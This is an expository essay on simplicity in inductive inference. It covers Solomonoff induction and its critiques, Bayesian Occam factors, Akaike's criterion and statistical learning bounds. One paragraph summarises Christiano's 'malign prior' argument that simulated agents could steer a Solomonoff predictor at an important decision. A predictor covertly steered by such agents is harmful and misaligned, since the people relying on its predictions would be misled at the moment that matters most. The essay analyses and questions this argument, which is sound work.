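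We can see the effect by swapping two program lengths in the table, so that "ten 0s, then always 1" takes 2 bits on the new machine and "always 0" takes 8. After ten 0s, the mixture now gives another 0 a probability of 1.6%, down from 98.4%. Neth calls such machines "gruesome", after Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the invented colour "grue". An emerald is grue if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has yet. All the emeralds observed so far are both green and grue, so we need a reason to predict that the next one will be green rather than blue. Solomonoff induction gives this reason only if we already have grounds for choosing a machine on which "green" is shorter.

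Nobody has found a principled way to choose the machine. Markus Müller tried to define a version of Solomonoff's prior that doesn't depend on the machine, and concluded in 2010 that no approach like his could remove the dependence completely. Solomonoff long considered this dependence a serious flaw. He later accepted the choice of machine as a subjective but unavoidable way of putting in prior information.

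The usual reply is that the choice of machine stops mattering as evidence accumulates. Any two Solomonoff priors dominate each other up to constants, so by a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, each prior assigns probability 1 to their predictions about the rest of the sequence coming to agree. In our example, if the eleventh bit is 0, the mixture on the gruesome machine loses 6 bits. But that bit also rules out "ten 0s, then always 1", so the mixture then gives another 0 a probability of over 99%.

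This reply is correct about the long run, except for some sequences on which two Solomonoff priors never agree. But it doesn't help someone who has seen only ten 0s and wants to know what to expect next. We also can't say in advance how long agreement will take, since the constant could be a million bits.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a more radical reply in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They concede that any prior can count as a preference for simplicity, because we can always invent a language in which the hypotheses it favours are short. They favour accessible programs instead of looking for the right language. A program is accessible if it is short for someone who can use all the information they already have. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a reader who has memorised the play needs only the words "Text of Hamlet" to produce it. Similarly,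 if we have access to a better programming language, a short program can look it up and use it.

They prove that, up to a constant, their predictor's loss exceeds any rival's by at most the amount of information the rival's code contains about the data beyond what we already know. So a rival can do much better only if its author, in effect, knew some of the answers in advance.

This is a good reason to use such a predictor if we could, but it doesn't show that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. Ebtekar and colleagues claim only that no realistic alternative would do much better, not that the predictions will be accurate. Two people who start with different information could make opposite predictions about the eleventh bit, and the theorem would apply equally to both.

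### Putnam's diagonal argument

A more basic problem is that no computer can run Solomonoff induction. To build the mixture, we would need a list of exactly those programs that compute probability measures. No algorithm can produce this list, because no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will give an answer or run forever.

We might hope to find another method that is just as general and that a computer could run. Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that there isn't one, as part of a critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Suppose that a predictor P has two properties:

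1. P is computable.
2. On every computable sequence, the probabilities that P gives to the correct next bits converge to 1.

We can use P to construct a sequence that it predicts badly. At each step, we calculate the probability that P gives to a 1, based on the bits so far. If it is less than 50%, we make the next bit a 1. Otherwise, we make it a 0. Either way, P gave the actual bit a probability of at most 50%.

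Since P is computable, this procedure and the sequence it generates are too. By the second property, P's probabilities for the correct bits should converge to 1, but by construction they never rise above 50%. So no predictor can have both properties. P also incurs a loss of at least 1 bit at every step, whereas the program that generates the sequence could predict it without loss, so P's excess loss grows without limit.

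Laplace's rule of succession is a simple case. After n bits, of which k were 1s, it assigns a probability of (k + 1) / (n + 2) to the next bit being a 1. This starts at 1/2, so Putnam's procedure makes the first bit a 0. The probability then drops to 1/3, so the second bit is a 1. It returns to 1/2, so the third bit is a 0, and the sequence continues 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The pattern is simple, but Laplace's rule never gives the correct bit a probability above 50%. A better predictor would learn this sequence but fail on another. We could add each such sequence to its list of hypotheses, but the improved predictor would still be computable, so Putnam's procedure would produce a new sequence on which it fails.

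### Why semi-computable measures don't help

Solomonoff and Leonid Levin, who later made the theory rigorous, tried to get around this kind of argument by widening the class of hypotheses. The idea comes from a similar problem about functions on whole numbers. Suppose an algorithm could list all the programs that return a whole number for every whole-number input, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be such a program. But it would differ from f₁ at 1, from f₂ at 2 and so on, so it couldn't be on the list. So no algorithm can produce the list. The contradiction disappears if we include programs that sometimes run forever, because fₙ(n) may then have no value. An algorithm can list all of these programs by listing every possible piece of code.

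For prediction, the corresponding step is to include programs that might stop producing bits. The probabilities of x0 and x1 can then add up to less than the probability of x, because the output may end after x. We can approximate these probabilities from below by running the machine on more and more inputs for longer and longer, adding some probability whenever another input produces x. The estimate never goes down and approaches the true value. Measures that we can approximate this way are called semi-computable. An algorithm can list them all, and a suitable mixture of them is itself semi-computable. The mixture therefore belongs to the class and dominates every member of it. Putnam's argument shows that no mixture can do this for the class of computable measures.

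A prediction is a ratio, ξ(x1) / ξ(x). Our estimates of both numbers can only rise, but the ratio falls whenever the estimate of ξ(x) rises proportionally faster, so we can't tell whether our current estimate of the prediction is too high or too low.

Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no calculation could approximate the predictions from below. If one could, we could use it to build a computable sequence on which the predictor fails. We write 1s, and after each one we run the approximation for longer on every stretch of 1s so far. Eventually it shows that, after some number of 1s, the predictor gives another 1 a probability above 50%. This must happen because an endless run of 1s is computable and the predictor converges on every computable sequence. We then keep only that number of 1s, add a 0, and start again from there. Repeating this forever produces a computable sequence on which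 the predictor infinitely often gives a 1 more than 50% when the next symbol is 0. The predictor therefore doesn't converge on this sequence, which contradicts the assumption that it converges on every computable one.

This leaves a procedure whose estimates eventually converge, although we never know how close they are. Widening the class again to include all predictors of this weaker kind doesn't help, because Putnam's original argument then applies to the wider class. Anyone who wants an actual prediction also has to stop calculating at some point. If a computable rule determines when they stop, their predictor is computable, and there is a computable sequence that it will never learn.

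### Neth's dilemma

Defenders usually accept that Solomonoff induction can't be carried out exactly and recommend approximating it. For example, we could limit the length and running time of the programs we consider, and raise the limits as computers improve. Solomonoff thought his prior could still serve as a "gold standard" for methods of induction.

Neth grants that approximation may answer the worry about computability, and that long-run convergence may answer the worry about the choice of machine. But he objects that we can't give both answers together. The convergence theorem applies only to priors that assign probability zero to the same events. Full Solomonoff priors meet this condition. But by Putnam's argument, every computable prior assigns probability zero to some computable sequence, and two computable priors may do so for different sequences.

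Suppose Alice's prior treats every bit as the flip of a fair coin. Bob gives half his credence to the same hypothesis and half to the hypothesis that every bit is 0. Both priors are computable, so each could count as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg notes that for any computable predictor, we can find a universal machine and limits that make it such an approximation. If the first twenty bits are all 0, Bob is more than 99.999% sure that the next bit will be 0, while Alice still says 50%. As more 0s arrive, Bob's probability that they will continue forever approaches 1, while Alice's stays at zero.

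Neth concludes that defenders must either use computable approximations, in which case the choice of machine may keep influencing their predictions however much data they collect, or insist on convergence, which requires a prior that no person or computer can use.

One response is to allow only approximations that assign probability zero to the same events. But they would all exclude some of the same computable sequences, and Solomonoff induction was meant to be able to learn any computable pattern. Another response is that our real prior is the ideal one, and the approximations are only tools for working out what it implies. Neth doubts that we could have such a prior. It seems plausible that any physical reasoner can only represent and act on a computable one.

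The dilemma doesn't show that the approximations predict badly. Dominance holds for any mixture, so a version with limits on length and running time still has a bounded excess loss relative to every program within those limits. But it is no longer universal, because the machine and the limits determine which patterns it can learn. This is a problem for anyone who hoped Solomonoff's prior would make personal assumptions about the world unnecessary, though not for subjective Bayesians, who already think priors express such assumptions.

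### Whether simplicity does any of the work

Even if we ignore these problems, we can ask what the guarantees have to do with Occam's razor. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam’s Razor*, reconstructs the argument that many writers on the subject suggest:

1. Solomonoff's predictors favour simplicity, in the sense that they expect sequences to continue in the most compressible way.
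2. Solomonoff's predictors are reliable in essentially every case.
3. So predictors that favour simplicity are reliable in essentially every case.

"Essentially every case" means every case in which the process that generates the data is at least semi-computable. Sterkenburg argues that the first premise, properly understood, contains the same assumption. He relies on a theorem by Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter, which shows that two ways of constructing Solomonoff's predictors yield exactly the same set. One is to feed random bits to each possible universal machine. The other is to take all the mixtures that give every semi-computable measure a positive weight, using any weights that are themselves semi-computable.

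Favouring simplicity in the first premise therefore amounts to assuming that a semi-computable process generates the data. The conclusion is only that predictors based on this assumption are reliable when it is true. A Bayesian mixture over any countable set of hypotheses is likewise reliable when the set contains the true hypothesis, whether or not the hypotheses are simple.

The proof of dominance supports this diagnosis because it doesn't use program length. Suppose one hypothesis has a 10-bit program and another has a 100-bit program. With Solomonoff's weights, the mixture's excess loss is at most 10 bits against the first and 100 bits against the second. If we swap the weights, the limits swap too, and the mixture is still consistent. Sterkenburg concludes that dominance is what makes Solomonoff's predictors reliable, and that it isn't clear what Occam's razor adds.

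Rathmanner and Hutter see Solomonoff's prior as a compromise between Occam's razor and Epicurus's older advice to keep every theory consistent with the observations. The prior keeps all computable hypotheses but gives simpler ones more weight. This description is accurate, but the theorems require only that every hypothesis get a positive weight, which is the part from Epicurus. The preference for simpler hypotheses, which comes from Occam, affects only the size of the constants.

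Defenders could reply that the constants matter, because a predictor that favours short programs will learn simple patterns quickly and complex ones slowly. That is an advantage if most of the patterns we meet are simple, but we wanted to know whether they are. The normalisation argument does not help either, because it lets us rank any finite number of hypotheses however we like.

In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg adds that even the link with compression depends on how we describe the predictors. We can get the same set of predictors by replacing the fair coin flips with bits from any of many other computable random processes, and a sequence's probability then no longer neatly matches the length of its programs. He also finds little practical advice in the theory. Telling researchers to approximate Solomonoff induction comes close to telling them to consider as many hypotheses as possible,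 because each approximation loses the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. To choose between approximations, they need some other reason to expect certain patterns, as they do with any learning method.

In 2016 he thought the theory's most interesting use might be to show that Solomonoff's predictor does as well as any method we could design, but in 2026 he concluded that this fails too, because the predictor is not a method we could use.

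### Agents inside simulated worlds

The guarantees limit the total error but not when errors occur, which matters for a strange objection from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in them. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an online post presenting the argument, suggests that such beings would have a reason to influence anyone who uses the prior. They could run simulations that match our observations up to an important decision and then diverge, so that a predictor using the prior would take their plans into account. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, written by a former sceptic, finds no obvious logical flaw in this. But the argument requires a simple universe in which intelligent life evolves fairly quickly, has enormous computing power and cares about influencing other universes. The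 hypothesis also loses weight each time an expected intervention fails to happen, and the post guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. If a 100-bit program describes our world correctly, such beings could add at most 100 bits to the predictor's total loss, but all of that loss might fall on the most important prediction.

### Outcomes that correct the predictor

All of these guarantees depend on a stream of outcomes. After each prediction, the predictor receives the next bit and shifts weight away from the hypotheses that gave it less probability. A bad choice of machine does limited damage because later bits can correct for it.

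Suppose we write 1 for every Sunday that Anna visits her father and 0 for every Sunday she stays home. With enough Sundays, Solomonoff induction would predict her visits about as well as any program could. One program might calculate the probability of a visit from a sincere wish to go and a tendency to get tired, and another from indifference and occasional guilt. If the two programs always give the same probabilities, they calculate the same measure, so they count as a single hypothesis in the mixture.

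We could keep them separate by giving each program its own weight. If the first takes 50 bits and the second takes 60, the odds start at 1,024 to 1 in favour of sincerity, and observing more Sundays will not change them. On another machine the lengths might be reversed, and the odds would stay at 1,024 to 1 against sincerity. Both machines would predict her visits equally well, so the theorems give us no reason to trust one machine's account of what she wants over the other's.

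We won't observe a bit on Monday that shows whether Anna does wrong by staying home. We could instead use people's judgments about her as the sequence, but the predictor would then learn to predict what people will say, including any mistakes they regularly make. If there are no moral truths and Anna is deciding what to care about, no later outcome could show that her choice was a bad prediction.

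## The Bayesian Occam factor

A preference for simpler models can arise even if the prior doesn't favour them. Suppose we give a simple model and a complex one the same prior credence. If the data fit both models, the simple one will usually end up with the higher credence, because it allowed for fewer results and so gave each of them a higher probability. Huemer considers this the most promising account of why simplicity counts in science.

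### Two models of a coin

Suppose we toss a coin ten times and record the sequence of heads and tails. In one model, the coin is fair. This model has no free parameters, and it gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences a probability of 1/1,024.

The other model says that the coin has some fixed probability of heads, θ, but doesn't say what it is. For a given θ, a particular sequence with k heads has a probability of θᵏ(1 − θ)¹⁰⁻ᵏ. To find the probability that the model as a whole gives to the sequence, we average over the possible values of θ. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average is

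P(sequence | unknown bias) = ∫₀¹ θᵏ(1 − θ)¹⁰⁻ᵏ dθ = k!(10 − k)! / 11!

This average is the model's marginal likelihood. If two models have equal prior probability, their posterior odds equal the ratio of their marginal likelihoods.

| Heads in ten tosses | Fair coin | Unknown bias | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/1,024 | 1/2,772 | 2.7 to 1 for the fair coin |
| 7 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,320 | 1.3 to 1 for the fair coin |
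| 8 | 1/1,024 | 1/495 | 2.1 to 1 for unknown bias |
| 9 | 1/1,024 | 1/110 | 9.3 to 1 for unknown bias |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/11 | 93 to 1 for unknown bias |

With five heads, θ = 0.5 fits the sequence exactly as well as the fair-coin model. But the unknown-bias model also includes values such as 0.1 and 0.9, which make an even split very unlikely and so lower the model's average likelihood. With seven heads, the fair-coin model still does slightly better, even though a coin with θ = 0.7 would produce that sequence 2.3 times as often as a fair coin. With nine heads, the better fit outweighs the penalty from averaging, and the unknown-bias model does better.

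### The price of a free parameter

The same calculation works for any model M with a parameter w and data D:

P(D | M) = ∫ P(D | w, M) p(w | M) dw

Here p(w | M) is the prior over the parameter within the model, which is separate from the prior probability of the model itself. MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), derives an approximation that shows where the penalty comes from. Suppose that only values close to some best value ŵ fit the data well. The function inside the integral then has a single peak at ŵ, and we can approximate the area under it by a rectangle. The height of the rectangle is P(D | ŵ, M) × p(ŵ | M). Its width, δ, is the width of the posterior, which is the range of values that remain plausible after the data. If the prior was spread evenly over a range of width Δ, then p(ŵ | M) = 1/Δ, so

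P(D | M) ≈ P(D | ŵ, M) × δ/Δ

The first term is the likelihood of the best-fitting parameter value. The second is the Occam factor, the fraction of the prior range that remains plausible given the data. MacKay suggests thinking of the model as a collection of equally likely submodels, only one of which remains plausible after seeing the data. If the data narrow the parameter to a hundredth of its prior range, the model's marginal likelihood is a hundredth of its best-fit likelihood.

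In the coin example Δ is 1. After nine heads in ten flips, the best-fitting value of θ is 0.9, which makes the sequence about 40 times as probable as a fair coin does. The Occam factor is about 0.23, and multiplying the two gives the odds of 9.3 to 1 in the table.

The penalty grows slowly with more data. The width of the posterior for θ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n tosses, so a hundred times as many tosses make the penalty only ten times as large. If the coin is biased, the unknown-bias model's advantage from fitting better grows exponentially with the number of tosses and eventually outweighs the penalty by any margin we choose.

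Each additional parameter usually adds its own penalty. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, considers the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. It fits both the rule "add 4" and the rule that turns each number x into −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11. The next number is 15 by the first rule and about −19.9 by the second.

The first rule belongs to a model that starts with one number and repeatedly adds another. If both could be any whole number from −50 to 50, only one of the 101 × 101 combinations produces the sequence, so the marginal likelihood is about 1 in 10,000. The second rule belongs to a model with a starting number and three adjustable fractions. MacKay lets each numerator range from −50 to 50 and each denominator from 1 to 50, and gets a marginal likelihood of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². With equal priors, the sequence's four terms are enough to favour the addition model by about forty million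 to one.

### Flexibility without parameters

Murray and Ghahramani (2005) show in *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor* that the Occam factor doesn't penalise parameters as such. They calculated the marginal likelihoods of four models for all 512 ways of giving nine points on a grid one of two labels. The model with no parameters was in one sense complex, because it gave every kind of pattern the same probability, 1/512. It did worse than the others on tidy patterns, such as those with a straight boundary between the two labels, but better on many untidy ones.

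We can also rewrite the unknown-bias model of the coin without a parameter. In the new version, every number of heads from 0 to 10 is equally likely, and for a given number of heads, every order is equally likely. This version has nothing to adjust, but each sequence has the same probability as in the unknown-bias model, so comparing it with other models gives the same results.

Whether a simple model allows for fewer results depends on how we describe the results. The fair-coin model spreads its probability evenly over all 1,024 sequences of ten tosses. It makes a sharper prediction than the unknown-bias model only about the number of heads, giving an even split a probability of 25% compared with 9%. A model gains support under Bayes' rule when it gave the actual data a high probability. Simple models often do this, but we have to check each case.

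### One cause or two

In Huemer's case of the lamp and the computer, a power failure is the better explanation only if both went off at the same moment. To calculate how much the timing matters, suppose that in an average six months the power fails twice, for two hours each time. Over those six months, the bulb has a 50% chance of burning out and the computer has a 20% chance of crashing, and these faults are independent.

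In the first version, you are at home, and the bulb and the computer go off in the same minute. Six months contain about 263,000 minutes, so the chance that a power failure begins in a given minute is about 1 in 131,000. The chance that the bulb and the computer fail separately in that minute is about 1 in 690 billion. A power failure is therefore about five million times as likely as two separate faults.

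In the second version, you return after six months and find the bulb and the computer both off. A power failure explains this only if the power is off when you arrive, which has a chance of about 1 in 1,100 (4 hours out of 4,380). The chance that both devices have failed at some point is 10%, so two faults are now about 110 times as likely as a power failure.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a general principle for such cases. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, when simultaneous events are correlated, it is more likely that a single event caused both. Sober has looked for the conditions under which this is true. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he usually finds assumptions that guarantee a higher likelihood for the simpler hypothesis, and then asks whether they are plausible.

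For common causes, the central calculation is short. Suppose a possible cause occurs with probability p. Event X has a probability of x if the cause occurs and a if it doesn't, and event Y has corresponding probabilities of y and b. If X and Y share the cause and are otherwise independent, then

P(X and Y | one cause) = pxy + (1 − p)ab

If they instead have separate, independent causes with the same probabilities, then

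P(X and Y | two causes) = [px + (1 − p)a] × [py + (1 − p)b]

Subtracting the second from the first leaves p(1 − p)(x − a)(y − b). The difference is positive whenever the cause is neither certain nor impossible and makes both events more likely. Suppose 10% of meals are contaminated, and a guest has a 90% chance of falling ill after a contaminated meal and a 10% chance otherwise. The probability that two guests both fall ill is 9% if they shared a meal and about 3.2% if they ate separate meals.

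The result holds only if the probabilities are the same under both hypotheses. They differ in the second version of the lamp case, where the separate faults had six months to happen and the power failure had only a few hours.

Other assumptions can fail too. In Sober's example in *The probabilistic turn*, Susan sees a red sailboat on a lake on Monday and a red sailboat there on Tuesday. Suppose 30% of the boats are red. The probability of seeing red both times is then 30% if she saw the same boat twice and 9% if she saw two boats chosen independently. But if the only boats on the lake belong to a club that paints them all red, the match is not evidence about how many boats she saw.

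Biologists have used the same reasoning about the origin of life. Sober recounts in *Parsimony* that Francis Crick argued that all current life has a single ancestor because all organisms use the same genetic code. Crick assumed that the code was a "frozen accident" that natural selection then kept from changing. If so, a shared code would be likely if life had a single origin and very unlikely if it had 27 independent ones. The preference for one ancestor is only as strong as the case for this assumption, because if chemistry had permitted only one code, every origin would have produced it, and its universality would not favour a single ancestor.

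### How wide the prior should be

The most serious objection is that the penalty depends on the prior over a model's parameters. If we double the range of values we consider possible for a parameter, we roughly halve the marginal likelihood, even if the model fits the data just as well.

A real coin shows how much this can matter. Green Tea Press' *Hypothesis Testing* discusses a problem from MacKay's textbook about a Belgian one-euro coin that came up heads 140 times in 250 spins. A statistics lecturer told *The Guardian* that this looked "very suspicious", because a fair coin would give a result as extreme less than 7% of the time. However, if the alternative is that every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the spins favour the fair coin by about 2.1 to 1. If we spread the prior evenly from 0.4 to 0.6, because we might think a coin is unlikely to be more biased than that, the same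 spins favour a biased coin by about 2.2 to 1.

MacKay replies that there is no inference without assumptions, and that the details of the prior don't affect the qualitative result that a model with more parameters suffers an Occam factor. He also treats two different priors over the same parameter as two different models, which we can compare using the data. In the euro coin example, the narrower prior still carries a penalty, as he says, but the penalty no longer outweighs the better fit. We therefore need to know which prior is reasonable to judge whether the coin is biased. A uniform prior over all numbers would have infinite width, which would make the Occam factor meaningless, so MacKay insists on priors that sum to 1.

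In some cases the choice of width hardly matters. Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, reconsider a dispute from the 1920s about Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun was advancing faster than astronomers could explain with Newton's theory. They measured the excess at 41.6 arc-seconds per century, with a standard deviation of about 2. (An arc-second is 1/3,600 of a degree.) Einstein's general relativity predicted 42.9, with no adjustable quantities. Defenders of Newton could add one to his theory, such as a small change to the exponent in the law of gravitation, and choose its value to match the measurement.

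Jefferys and Berger gave the adjusted theory a bell-shaped prior for the excess, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 50 arc-seconds, because a much larger effect would have shown up in the orbits of other planets. The measurement then favours general relativity by 28.6 to 1, although the best version of the adjusted theory fits slightly better.

They then let the standard deviation take any value. The odds never fall below 27.76 to 1, because a wide prior spreads probability over values far from 41.6 and a narrow one gives too little probability to a value so far from zero. More generally, they report that any prior that is symmetric around zero and decreases on both sides leaves general relativity ahead by at least 15 to 1.

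This largely answers the worry about the prior's width for Mercury, but it still assumes that the prior is symmetric around zero. Sober objects that having no reason to expect an asymmetry is not a reason to expect symmetry. A prior concentrated at 41.6 would put the adjusted theory ahead by about 1.2 to 1. Nobody had grounds for such a prior before the measurement, but that is a judgment about what astronomers knew at the time and doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. The euro coin is harder, because reasonable priors lead to opposite conclusions.

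### From models to specific hypotheses

The argument so far compares whole models. It does not seem to apply to two specific curves, such as the line y = 1 + 2x and the cubic that passes through the same three points. Neither curve has free parameters, and both fit the points perfectly, so their likelihoods are equal.

Huemer accepts this, but replies that filling in the parameters lowers a theory's prior probability. If the class of lines and the class of cubics start out equally probable, a specific cubic gets a lower prior than a specific line, because it fixes four coefficients rather than two.

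This is a hierarchical prior, so it depends on how we group hypotheses into models. We can always treat a single specific hypothesis as its own model. In an extreme case that MacKay discusses, the hypothesis is that the data had to be exactly what they were. The physicist E. T. Jaynes called this the "Sure Thing" hypothesis. For ten coin tosses, it gives the observed sequence a probability of 1, so if it and the fair-coin hypothesis have equal priors, the posterior odds favor it by 1,024 to 1.

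MacKay answers that the Sure Thing belongs to an immense class of similar hypotheses, each of which should get a tiny prior. In the coin example there are 1,024 such hypotheses, one for each sequence. If we divide 1% of our credence equally among them and give the rest to the fair coin, the hypothesis that matches the data ends up with a probability of 1%. This is the right result, but it comes from the prior over models. The Occam factor can replace a prior preference for simplicity only once we have decided which models should start with equal probability.

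### Explaining old data and predicting new data

Researchers in machine learning often use marginal likelihood to choose the model that will predict best. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, argue that it measures how probable the data were under the model before it learned from them, not how well the model predicts afterward.

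The difference is clearest if we take the observations one at a time:

P(D | M) = P(d₁ | M) × P(d₂ | d₁, M) × P(d₃ | d₁, d₂, M) × …

The negative logarithm of this is the total log loss from the last section. Bad early predictions count as much as bad late ones, although only the late predictions show how the model performs once it has learned from the data.

Suppose that 56 of the first 100 spins of the euro coin were heads, and 84 of the remaining 150. With a uniform prior over θ, the first 100 spins favour the fair coin by about 3.9 to 1, because the unknown-bias model has to estimate the bias from those same spins. The last 150 spins favour the unknown-bias model by about 1.9 to 1. The marginal likelihood combines both results, so it favours the fair coin overall. But if the true probability of heads is 56%, the unknown-bias model will predict the next spin better.

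Lotfi and colleagues propose a conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the early terms of the ordinary marginal likelihood. In their experiments it agreed better with performance on new data. They also show that ordinary marginal likelihood can be negatively correlated with performance when researchers use it to compare neural network designs. Part of the difficulty is that nobody can calculate the marginal likelihood exactly for such large models. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that the approximations that work at this scale are generally too loose for choosing between models.

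Maximising the marginal likelihood can also cause overfitting, which many people expect it to prevent. In one experiment, Lotfi and colleagues fitted a curve to a few points, using a small neural network to set the prior's mean. They then adjusted the network to maximise the marginal likelihood. The resulting prior assigned high probability to the observed points, much like a Sure Thing hypothesis, and the model's predictions elsewhere were confident and wrong. The conditional marginal likelihood does not solve this problem, because researchers can still tune a model to the observations being scored.

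Lotfi and colleagues nevertheless defend marginal likelihood for comparing fixed hypotheses, giving general relativity as an example. Their criticism therefore does not undermine the argument about Mercury, but it does show that the better supported of two models can make worse predictions.

### Data that the simple model could have failed to fit

General relativity gained its advantage because a measurement of 10 or 80 arc-seconds would have refuted it but not the adjusted Newtonian theory. Huemer stresses that a simple theory gains no support from being easier to refute until someone has made the observation. The support comes from ruling out results that only its rival could have accommodated.

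He argues that the account therefore doesn't support physicalism, the view that mental states are nothing over and above physical ones. Dualists, who deny this, can posit whatever laws they need to link brain states with experiences, and physicalists can likewise choose which physical states to identify with which experiences. Both views can fit any correlations that scientists find, so the correlations don't favour the view with fewer kinds of things.

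The Occam factor can help us choose between accounts of what Anna does. "She visits every Sunday when she isn't working" could easily have failed, so if it fitted a year of Sundays, it would be strongly favoured over "she visits on some Sundays and not on others". But it can't help us choose between the sincere, weak-willed Anna and the insincere one if each possible record of her behaviour is as probable on one account as on the other. Moral theories can gain support in this way only if some judgments about cases count as data that a theory could fail to fit. If Anna is choosing values and there are no moral truths, her options don't predict anything, so they have no marginal likelihoods to compare.

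## Guarantees that do not assume the truth is simple

A false model can predict well, so we may have a reason to use simple models that doesn't depend on how likely they are to be true. Akaike's criterion and statistical learning theory both offer such a reason. The philosopher Kevin Kelly instead defends simplicity as a way to reach the truth without unnecessary changes of mind.

### Akaike's penalty for parameters

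In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed a way to estimate how well a model will predict new data, using only the data we already have:

estimated accuracy = ln(likelihood of the best-fitting parameter values) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. Sober (2026) notes in *Ockham's Razor* that Akaike proved this estimate is unbiased. An unbiased estimate is correct on average over many samples, but it can be far off in any one of them.

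To see why the penalty is k, suppose we estimate a coin's probability of heads from 250 spins. Because we chose the estimate to fit those spins, it fits them better than the true probability does, by half a unit of log-likelihood on average. On the next 250 spins, it fits worse than the true probability does, by the same amount on average. The fit to the old spins therefore overstates the fit to new ones by one unit on average, and each further parameter adds another unit.

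For the euro coin's 140 heads in 250 spins, the log-likelihood is −173.3 if the coin is fair and −171.5 if the probability of heads is 0.56. Allowing for an unknown bias therefore improves the fit by 1.8 units. Akaike's criterion subtracts 1 unit for the extra parameter, so it favours the unknown-bias model. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a rough approximation to marginal likelihood, subtracts half of ln n per parameter, or 2.8 units here, so it favours the fair coin, as the marginal likelihood with a uniform prior did. According to Forster's *The new science of simplicity* (2002), no single criterion is best in all conditions. BIC does better when extra parameters remove little systematic error, and Akaike's criterion does better when they remove enough to outweigh the added sensitivity to noise.

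Suppose the true probability of heads is 56%. If we assume the coin is fair, we lose about 0.0072 units per new spin compared with someone who knows the true probability. If we use an estimate from n spins, we lose about 1/(2n) units on average, which is more than 0.0072 until n reaches about 70. So with fewer than about 70 spins to learn from, we will usually predict better by falsely assuming the coin is fair.

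Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought this result to philosophers in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994). Philosophers had generally held that data can't determine what form a curve should take, so we must rely on priors, simplicity or background theory. Forster and Sober replied that data can support a choice of form, because we can use them to estimate how accurately each form will predict. John Norton, in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, recalls that this was "quite a revelation".

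The result holds only if the same process produces the old and new data, and if the parameter estimates vary from sample to sample in a roughly bell-shaped way, which usually requires a lot of data. A penalty of exactly k also assumes that the model contains the truth or comes close to it.

We must also choose the models before looking at the data. After seeing 140 heads, we could propose that the probability of heads is exactly 0.56. This hypothesis has no adjustable parameters, so it incurs no penalty and scores a full unit better than the unknown-bias model. Forster and Sober themselves raised this difficulty, known as the subfamily problem. Sterkenburg answers a version of it by pointing out that such guarantees apply to procedures we fix before sampling. We chose 0.56 because it matched the spins, so its fit to them exaggerates how well it will predict, just as the fit of an adjustable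 parameter does.

### How small classes limit overfitting

Statistical learning theory gives guarantees that hold for samples of any size, even if the truth is not in the model. Suppose conservationists want to count the sea bass passing an underwater camera, an example Sterkenburg adapts from a textbook. They label 10,000 pictures by hand as showing a sea bass or not. A learning method then searches a model, which learning theorists call a hypothesis class, for a rule to classify new pictures. A rule's sample error is the proportion of labelled pictures it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it will get a new picture wrong.

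For a single rule chosen in advance, the probability that its true error exceeds its sample error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of pictures. This is Hoeffding's inequality. If the class H contains |H| rules, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most |H| times as large. Setting |H|e^(−2nε²) equal to a small number d and solving for ε gives the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − d, every rule in the class satisfies

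true error ≤ sample error + √[(ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / (2n)]

The table shows the margin, which is the square-root term, for n = 10,000 and d = 0.05.

| Rules in the class | Margin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 |
| 2¹⁰ | 0.022 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 0.060 |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.187 |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1.86 |

If the best of 1,024 rules misclassifies 5% of the sample, we can be confident that its true error is at most about 7%. For the best of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules, the limit is about 24%. With enough rules, the limit exceeds 100% and tells us nothing.

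Many classes are infinite, such as all the straight lines that could divide a plane in two. For these, theorists replace ln|H| with a measure based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can do this for three points but never for four. If four points form a square and each pair of opposite corners has its own label, no line separates the two pairs. The VC dimension can differ sharply from the number of parameters. The waves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but their VC dimension is infinite because there are sets of points of any size that they can label in every possible way.

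In 2025 Sterkenburg turned these results into what he calls a means-ends argument for Occam's razor. He argues that we should want a guarantee that a rule's performance on the sample indicates its performance on new cases. We can have this guarantee only if the class of rules is simple, meaning that its VC dimension is finite, and the guarantee gets stronger as the dimension falls. So we should keep the class as simple as our knowledge of the problem allows. Without that last condition, we would choose a class containing only one rule, which leaves nothing to learn.

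A small class may also contain no good rules. Suppose the best of 2¹⁰ rules gets 30% of the sample wrong and the best of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ gets 5% wrong. The upper limits on their true errors are then about 32% and 24%, so the larger class has the better guarantee. If the small class's best rule had got only 15% wrong, its limit would have been about 17%, and it would have had the better guarantee despite its worse fit. Structural risk minimisation makes this trade-off between fit and class size over a sequence of classes.

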